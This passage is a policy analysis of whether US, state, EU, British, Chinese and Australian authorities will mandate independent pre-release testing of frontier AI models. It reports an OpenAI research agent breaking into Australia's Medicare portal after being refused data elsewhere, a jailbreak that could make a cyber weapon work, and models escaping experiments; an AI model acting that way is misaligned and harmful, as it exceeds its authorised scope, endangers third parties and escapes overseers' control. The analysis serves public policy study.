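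Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal basis plausible but uncertain. A model's weights are technology in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. They send questions to its servers and get answers back. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely, and in January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The department could argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objects that the letter named the two models but did not specify any controlled items among their outputs.

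The letter worked despite these doubts. Anthropic complied within hours, before a court could have examined the department's reasoning. The Commerce Department therefore has considerable capacity to stop a model quickly, at least when the developer has foreign users and wants to stay on good terms with the government. It would have less power over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

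Stopping a model is also different from running an assessment system. The letter did not create a test that the next model would have to pass, and CAISI, the department's testing office, is still small. The department could run compulsory assessments only after Congress gave it the authority and the money.

### Safety, or control for other ends?

The next few months help to show what the administration wanted.

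| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Both Anthropic models return |
| 8 July | News breaks that the government has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 4 August | The White House reviews its finished testing framework with companies but will not publish it |
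| 30 October | The government refuses to release any of its records on the framework |

Sacks defended the letter on safety grounds. He said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way to get past Fable's safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. Neither side had published enough evidence for outsiders to check which account was right.

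The government and Anthropic already had a bad relationship. The Defense Department had been trying since February to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar skills. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the decision for resting on no formal testing or agreed threshold, which made it hard to tell whether it was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company that officials disliked.

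Later events suggest that retaliation against Anthropic was not the administration's only motive. It eased the restrictions after two weeks, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The administration also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to hold back GPT-5.6, even though it had a better relationship with OpenAI. It would have had no reason to do so if it had wanted only to hurt Anthropic.

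OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that opposes Trump on most matters. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The two articles count as one expert opinion because Conner wrote both, although he says that experts from across the political spectrum agree with him about the licensing.

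The government's secrecy about its framework for evaluating AI models is the best evidence about its motive. Only the companies that might take part knew the framework (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

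Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself. It withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, material that other statutes protect, and privileged internal documents. A government that cared only about safety would have good reason to hide its cyber tests, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an enemy could learn what the government fears. It would have less reason to hide who decides, how long they have, and how a company can appeal.

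Publishing those rules would have limited the administration's discretion, because anyone could then compare how it treated Anthropic and OpenAI. Without public rules, officials can still reward friends. Conner imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or who blocks one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. He gives no evidence that either has happened.

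The administration is clearly willing to restrict a model when its officials see a threat to national security. It has shown much less willingness to limit its own discretion, as a statute with fixed tests, independent assessors and appeals to a court would. Its interventions are therefore evidence that it would stop another dangerous model, but only weak evidence that it would help pass such a statute. They may even make it less interested in one, since it already has much of the control that a statute would give it, with fewer limits.

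### Four federal proposals

Federal safety proposals still leaned towards disclosure in June 2026, when legislators published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that backers circulate for comment before formally introducing it. The Congressional Research Service describes the draft as a set of transparency and assessment frameworks with security testing of frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury described what appears to be the same draft as bipartisan and said it would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

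By December the main proposals were stricter, as Hashim and colleagues show:

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Bipartisan draft | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Draft from Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Enforcement | Disclosure, assessment and security testing | New Commerce regulator, with independent verification organisations | New Commerce regulator, with independent verification organisations | New Commerce regulator, with government evaluators inside companies |
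| Binding federal safety standards | Not in the research service's summary | No | Models need approval | Yes |
| Power to block | Not in the research service's summary | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes, with emergency orders almost at once |
| State laws | Overrides some for a time | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones |

The MONITOR Act fits the stated change most closely, because developers could not release an advanced model without approval. The SAFE AI Act also fits, because government evaluators would test each model before the company used it internally or sold it. The FRONTIER Act requires independent audits, but it would meet the stated change only if its final text made developers wait for the audit before release. A campaigner who treated all three as the same law would overestimate the support for each.

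The SAFE AI Act goes furthest beyond testing. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. The act's weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it is signed. If Trump signed it on the last day of 2027, the testing duties would begin in the middle of 2029.

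A bill can also lose sponsors when its text is made stronger. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-led the original FRONTIER Act but had not formally joined the revised version by early December, although Trahan was still talking to him. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three bills and the only one with a Republican backing it, so strictness alone does not explain who sponsors a bill. But one Republican is far fewer than a bill needs in the Senate.

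### Why wide support has not produced a law

In September, politicians across the political spectrum were calling for action. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing party leaders for a vote on their joint bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Kennedy, a conservative from Louisiana, wanted an AI kill switch and that Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, wanted to ban superintelligence. None of these measures had a timetable for a vote.

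One obstacle is that agreement on "a law" can hide disagreement on every actual text. Suppose that 75 of the 100 senators say they want a federal AI safety law, but they divide over whether it should override state laws:

| Invented group | Senators | Votes for a law that keeps state laws | Votes for a law that overrides them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Want a law only if it keeps state laws | 35 | 35 | 0 |
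| Want a law only if it overrides them | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Would accept either | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Want no law | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **50** | **40** |

Neither version reaches the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. A poll that asked senators only whether they supported a federal safety law would find a large majority but show none of this. A compromise would have to win over at least ten of the 25 without losing anyone else. The temporary override of state laws in the June draft is one attempt at this.

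Disagreement about who should set the standards causes the same problem. In September, members of the Senate Commerce Committee were holding bipartisan talks that OpenAI supported. Gold and Wu found that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the result might let the industry police itself. Groups that wanted a strict law had a reason to delay a weak one, since Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after legislating on it.

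Party leaders can also stop a bill without voting against it. The Speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. A leader who never schedules a vote spares his members a difficult choice and leaves no record of how they would have voted. Bills with enough support sometimes get around this as part of a larger bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, but the leaders who negotiate the larger bill still have to agree.

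### What the November elections changed

Following the November midterm elections, Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas. New committee chairs will decide which AI bills to take up, and a new Speaker will decide which reach the House floor. This change removes the most obvious obstacle to a vote in the House. Hearings may also force companies and officials to disclose facts that strengthen the case for a law, or at least make that case harder for members to ignore.

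Democrats will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. All bills from the old Congress lapse when the new one begins, so even those introduced in December will have to start again. Sponsors who already have a text can easily reintroduce it, but any committee approval a bill won in 2026 will no longer count.

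Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI separately. Divided control makes it more likely than before that a Democratic Congress could offer him some preemption in exchange for compulsory assessment. The three December proposals all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Protecting those laws may be an opening bid, but if it is a condition that many Democrats will not give up, the most plausible deal with the president will not be possible.

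Congress is the only body that can pass the law, but its capacity depends on finding one text that 60 senators and the president will accept, so passage is far from certain even if its leaders make a serious attempt. Its willingness has clearly grown, since vague calls for action have turned into detailed bills. But the leaders have not yet made a sustained attempt, and what Congress does in the first months of 2027 will be much better evidence of its willingness than the speeches of 2026. One sign to look for is a committee vote on a named bill by the summer, because a bill still in committee then will probably miss the deadline.

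### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can investigate AI companies without waiting for Congress. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as part of an inquiry begun that summer. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

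The FTC is using its long-standing power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. To prove a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. A chatbot that leaks private conversations fits this test fairly well. The test is much harder to apply to a model that escapes from an internal experiment before anyone has bought it, although such a model may be more dangerous.

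The FTC has a better chance with deception cases, because AI companies have made so many public promises. If a developer advertises that outsiders test all its models and then releases one they haven't tested, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive. This gives some legal force to voluntary promises. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises so vaguely that nobody can prove they broke them.

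The FTC cannot require approval before release, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. But it can settle a case by getting the company to accept an order, then fine the company if it breaks that order. In 2011, Google and Facebook each agreed to orders that required independent assessments of their privacy practices every two years for 20 years. Facebook later paid $5 billion for violating its order.

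Facebook's case also shows how an independent assessment can fail. PwC, an accounting firm hired by Facebook, reported that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users without their consent. An order requiring an AI developer to hire an assessor would need to specify what the assessor can see and how thoroughly it must test.

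The FTC has low capacity to bring about independent assessment across the industry, because it would have to proceed company by company and could not vote for the federal law. It has moderate capacity to do so for a single developer that has broken a promise. The subpoenas take staff time and risk a court fight, so they are good evidence that the agency is willing to investigate, but they do not show what it would ask for in a settlement.

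Its motives are also hard to separate from the president's. Trump removed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Andrew Ferguson, whom he made chairman that year, is a vice-chair of the SI Force. The agency sent demands to several companies, which makes a campaign against Anthropic alone less likely, but the demands are as consistent with a wish to control the whole industry as with concern for consumers.

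### The states

States have passed more AI safety law than Congress, although none has anything like the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks. The main measures differ a good deal in how close they come to independent assessment:

| Measure | Stage | Main duty | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Developers disclose how they use outside assessors but need not hire any |
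| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | A state office studies developers; no compulsory outside audit |
| California's SB 813 | Passed the legislature in 2026 | Provides for independent assessors | Supplies assessors |
| California's AB 1405 | Passed the legislature in 2026 | Sets rules for AI auditors | Regulates the people who audit |
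| Massachusetts proposal | Before the state Senate in 2026 | Hire independent evaluators every four months | Compulsory for large developers |

The version of SB 53 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.005 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, so the law depends more on companies' fear of embarrassment than on fines.

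SB 813 and AB 1405 address a different weakness, the shortage of trustworthy assessors. A federal law requiring outside assessment in 2028 would work better if California had already spent a year deciding who qualifies as an assessor. Both bills passed the legislature, which is evidence that California's legislators are willing to regulate AI, whatever the governor decides on each.

The Massachusetts proposal comes closest to the stated change, but it schedules evaluations by date rather than by model release. A developer that launched a new model the day after an evaluation could sell it for almost four months before it was evaluated. Adding an assessment before each major release would close this gap, but it would also create more work for evaluators, who are already scarce.

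States pass more AI legislation than Congress partly because fewer people can block it. Democrats control both chambers of the legislature and the governorship in California, New York and Massachusetts, and ordinary bills there need only a simple majority, with no equivalent of the U.S. Senate's 60-vote threshold. That leaves mainly the governor, who has considerable power to block or weaken bills. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if these maximums were cut to $1 million and $3 million.

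State laws also succeed with less capacity because most of them give officials less to do. Under a disclosure law, the developer writes the safety framework and runs the tests, and officials need only notice when a report is missing or false. To block releases, a state would need experts who could defend their judgement against the developer's. States are also not responsible for foreign policy or military strength, so the argument that regulation helps China is less persuasive to state legislators than to members of Congress.

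California's influence over AI developers partly makes up for what it lacks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, and any developer would be reluctant to give up its customers in the largest state economy. In practice, a safety framework that a company writes for California applies to the whole country.

States have little direct capacity to bring about the federal law, because they have no vote in Congress. They can still make others' attempts more likely to succeed, because each new state rule gives national companies another reason to prefer one federal standard. OpenAI has already asked Congress for one. California and Massachusetts have moderate capacity to require independent assessment within their own borders, and comparatively high willingness to do so. They are probably the most promising American actors for anyone who would accept a state rule as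 a first step.

### Should federal law override the states?

The administration has been trying to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, following an executive order on a national AI policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits can delay one and make other states more cautious. Full preemption requires Congress, and Congress has been reluctant. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium included no federal safety rule to replace the state laws, so the vote is weaker evidence of how the Senate would treat a bill that combined preemption with such a rule.

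Supporters of preemption are right that the strictest state can set the rule for people who have no vote there, because a developer usually sells the same model in every state. States may also impose different requirements. A developer might have to report an incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, and pay evaluators every four months in Massachusetts. The federal government also has intelligence about foreign attackers that no state can match. If some members of Congress will vote for compulsory assessment only in return for preemption, refusing preemption could mean that no federal law passes.

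SB 53's strictest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to file paperwork in several states. This weakens the common objection that differing state laws will overwhelm start-ups. Compliance would be a greater burden if states began to require different technical tests of the same model, because each test takes time from scarce experts.

The first argument against preemption is that state laws already exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told senators that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They asked for a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. A federal ceiling would stop California from responding to a new danger, and Congress and the president might take years to agree on their own response.

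A federal ceiling could leave a gap in regulation if it took effect before the federal duties did. Suppose Congress passed a law on 30 June 2027 that overrode state laws at once, but whose own duties began 18 months later, as most of the SAFE AI Act's would. Until the end of December 2028, neither the state laws nor the federal duties would bind developers. Drafters could avoid this by letting each state duty lapse only when an equivalent federal duty takes effect.

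A federal duty also protects nobody if the executive does not enforce it. The administration's conduct in 2026 makes this a serious worry, since it restricted one company's models by letter, cleared another's release in private and kept its testing rules secret. State attorneys general offer some protection against a weak or biased federal regulator. Congress could keep that protection and give companies a single standard by writing one federal rule and letting states enforce it in court. It already does this in some areas of consumer protection, including children's online privacy. Such a rule would remove most of the conflict between state requirements, but states would lose the power to go further than Congress.

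## The European Union, Britain, China and Australia assessed

Governments outside the United States have no part in passing the federal law, but they can set conditions for developers that want to do business on their territory. For these four governments, the change in question is therefore a binding law of their own that, by the end of 2027, requires an independent assessment of each frontier model before its developer releases it in that jurisdiction.

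| | Authority over frontier developers | Technical knowledge | Recent acts | Competing motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Broad, over any general-purpose model sold there | Growing, but thinly staffed | Began enforcing its rules for these models in August 2026 | A European AI industry; trade with the United States |
| Britain | Almost none in law | Among the best of any government | Tested OpenAI's newest models; has not passed the law it promised | Growth; the goodwill of the companies it tests |
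| China | Very broad, over Chinese developers | Strong, in companies and state-backed laboratories | Drafted export controls on AI | Competition with the United States; political control |
| Australia | Little so far | A small testing institute | Announced a regulator and mandatory duties | Data-centre investment; the American alliance |

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for the gravest dangers, if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must:

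- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware that holds it from attack.

None of these duties requires a developer to wait for an outsider's verdict. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes a little further. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to let independent evaluators examine their riskiest models, unless they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

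The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not enforce them. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate a model and get the access it needs to do so, order a company to fix a problem, and fine it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million, or 600 times the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53.

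The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents.

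Regnier's warning required little of the Commission. The requests are somewhat better evidence of willingness, because they use staff time and create a file that could support a fine. Both are still mild uses of strong powers, and a compulsory evaluation of an American company's model would be much stronger evidence. The unit that would carry out such an evaluation had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

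Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog. More staff would not solve this problem, because the Act governs models that companies place on the EU market, and it is less clear how far it covers a model that a developer is still testing in California. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved such models.

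Since 2025 the EU has also postponed parts of the Act:

| Provision | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

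National governments have been slow too. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for market surveillance was. But none of the postponements affects the duties on frontier models, and the same amendments added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The delays therefore suggest reluctance to burden European businesses that use AI more than reluctance to control American developers, though they do show that the EU is willing to reopen a law it has passed.

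The size of the European market still gives the EU leverage over American companies. If a developer earns 20 per cent of its revenue there, the largest fine, 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, equals 15 per cent of its annual European revenue, whereas leaving would cost it all of that revenue. Most developers would rather comply than leave. Meta refused to sign the code of practice but still has to obey the Act.

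The EU's control over its own market gives it less influence over what a developer does elsewhere. A company that dislikes an order can release its model in America first and in Europe months later, or never. The Commission can then keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it cannot stop the model from running on American servers. It must also expect resistance from the US government, which opposes international regulation of AI.

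The EU therefore has high capacity to police frontier models after their release. To make assessment before release compulsory, it would need to pass an amendment. That looks unlikely by the end of 2027, since the latest amendments mostly gave companies more time.

### Britain

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a test that few other governments could have run. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. AISI had three OpenAI models attack it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI's blog post on the test adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6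 Sol never succeeded.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network also had no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the test detected a large jump in ability between two generations of models. OpenAI had cooperated although no British law required it to.

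Britain could do little with the result except warn people. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. GPT-6.2 Astra was already in public use, and the institute could not have prevented its release.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) two weeks before the test. The report found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when officials think a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims and of a power to halt a release.

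Successive British governments have known about the problem for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Britain has tended to leave AI to existing regulators and wait to see whether that is enough. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful models but had not done so by July 2025, when the paper was written. The committee found no such law in November 2026.

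The British government has left its promise unkept for more than two years, and lack of capacity does not explain the delay well. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass its bills, and the House of Lords can hold up most of them for only about a year. The delay is therefore fairly strong evidence of low willingness.

The most likely reasons are economic. The committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to Britain's output, and ministers do not want to drive the companies away. Officials may also fear that a law would damage the relationships that give the institute its access. That fear is reasonable in the short run, but the companies can withdraw that access even without a law.

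By convention, a government answers a committee's report within two months, so this answer is due by mid-January 2027. A promise to "consider" the recommendations should barely change the estimate, but a published bill giving the institute a right of access would change it a lot. If ministers introduced the bill by the spring, Parliament could pass it before the deadline.

### China

China is the only one of the four that already checks AI services before they launch. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

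These checks mostly concern what the service tells people. The measures require its output to uphold "core socialist values" and also address discrimination, privacy and false information. A model could pass the checks and still be able to help someone design a pathogen. The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they do not cover a model that escapes during testing.

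China's work on severe harm has developed separately. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee published the second version of an AI safety framework that discusses loss of control over AI and the risk of AI helping people build weapons. The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. State-backed laboratories, including one in Shanghai, test models for such dangers.

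Beijing could probably combine the two faster than any of the other three governments could create a new system. It has a registration process, companies that are used to obeying it, and no opposition party that could block a new test. Its capacity to require assessment of Chinese models is therefore high. Its willingness is much harder to estimate, because outsiders see little of the debate among officials, and published guidance is weak evidence when it takes a government almost no effort to produce.

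On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the national export-control catalogue. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the most capable models as a main target.

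Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) reports that the ministries gave national security as their reason and spoke of "misuse and abuse". Despite that headline, the catalogue was still a draft, open for public comment until 15 November. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes the consultant Leonhard Xu as saying that companies would have to register their exports immediately, but that a control is usually not a ban.

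The exemptions make it doubtful that preventing severe harm was the draft's main purpose. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through programming interfaces, and that it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The draft would mainly stop foreigners from acquiring the technology itself. A foreign criminal could still send questions to a powerful Chinese model, or download one that its developer had already released.

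Like the US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the draft is good evidence that a government can restrict its own developers, but not that it wants a safety rule. The gap for open models also matters abroad. The British committee warned that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, which are hard to control after release. An assessment before release would be most useful for these models, and the Chinese government is best placed to require it.

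### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China held their own AI talks in the autumn of 2026. After President Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to begin discussions on AI, according to China Money Network. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The table draws on Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, all from 2026.

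| Point of agreement | Who reported it | On what record |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (September) | The United States | An American announcement |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump | His own remarks, without details |
| Keeping AI "always under human control" (November) | China | China's account of the talks |
| Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI (November) | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | His own remarks; no written statement released after the talks includes it |

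The promise about military decisions is the most specific but the least well documented. Without an agreed text, either government can later deny it or interpret it to suit itself. The incident channel is more useful as evidence, because outsiders may eventually learn whether officials used it when an AI agent escaped human control. None of the four points would require anyone to assess a frontier model.

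### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model, and when it failed to get non-public data from one agency, it tried another. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

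| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into Medicare's statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
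| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament.

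On 10 November, the Australian government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could heavily penalise companies that break mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, one of which suggested making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

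Australia was willing to regulate AI before the breach. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the government was already talking more toughly about AI and preparing laws for 2027, so some of the November plan would probably have come anyway. But the government moved from general plans to a named regulator with specific powers within two months of learning about the breach, which suggests that the incident made it more willing.

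New duties on American AI companies could also provoke the Trump administration, which Australia had already angered by banning social media for under-16s. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, thought ministers had either not expected a backlash or had decided that public concern at home mattered more. Accepting this risk is better evidence of willingness than regulating companies nobody will defend.

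The plan is still only an announcement, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that the government has set no date for the bill. The official review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, was also more cautious than the ministers, recommending only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting.

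Political interest tends to fade after an incident. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone advised campaigners in 2025 to draft proposals so they would be ready when an accident made governments pay attention. Australia was partly ready because it was already preparing national AI standards and could add the new duties to them. If no bill has appeared by mid-2027, assessors should lower their estimate.

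A duty to report would have removed only part of the delay, because most of it came before OpenAI noticed the breach. If Australian law had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, and OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, the report would have come by 15 August. That is 26 days earlier than it did, but still 57 days after the attack. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives companies a slight incentive not to look for breaches, so the law would need to require them to monitor agents while they run. No duty on OpenAI would have shortened the five days Services Australia then took to confirm the problem.

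Australia's willingness to make this change is probably the highest of the four, but its capacity is more doubtful. The governing Labor Party lacks a Senate majority, though it can pass the bill with support from either the Greens or the opposition. Enforcing it would be harder, because the institute needs people who can test frontier models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan.

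### What a state without major developers can do

The new Australian duties would apply to companies "operating in Australia" (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). Australia's main leverage over developers is therefore access to its market, and that leverage is weak because the market is small. If an assessment rule cost a developer $100 million a year, mainly through delays, and the developer earned $40 million a year in profit there, it would do better to leave than to comply.

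Small states gain influence by combining their markets only if they also combine their requirements. If four countries of this size adopted the same rule and accepted a single assessment, leaving all four would cost the developer $160 million and complying would still cost $100 million, so it would stay. If each country insisted on its own assessment, complying could cost $400 million and the developer would leave.

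Australia also has leverage because AI developers need land and electricity for data centres. OpenAI is a partner in a planned data centre in Sydney that still needs approval from New South Wales, and Anthropic has a local partner for one in Queensland that needs approval from the state and the national board that reviews foreign investment. Governments could make safety duties a condition of approval. The official review recommends encouraging frontier developers to do research and training in Australia "to maximise leverage". A data centre cannot easily move abroad, so a regulator would have something to act against. But economists expect Australia's data centres to be worth A$150 billion by 2030, and a government that is counting on the money may not want to use this leverage.

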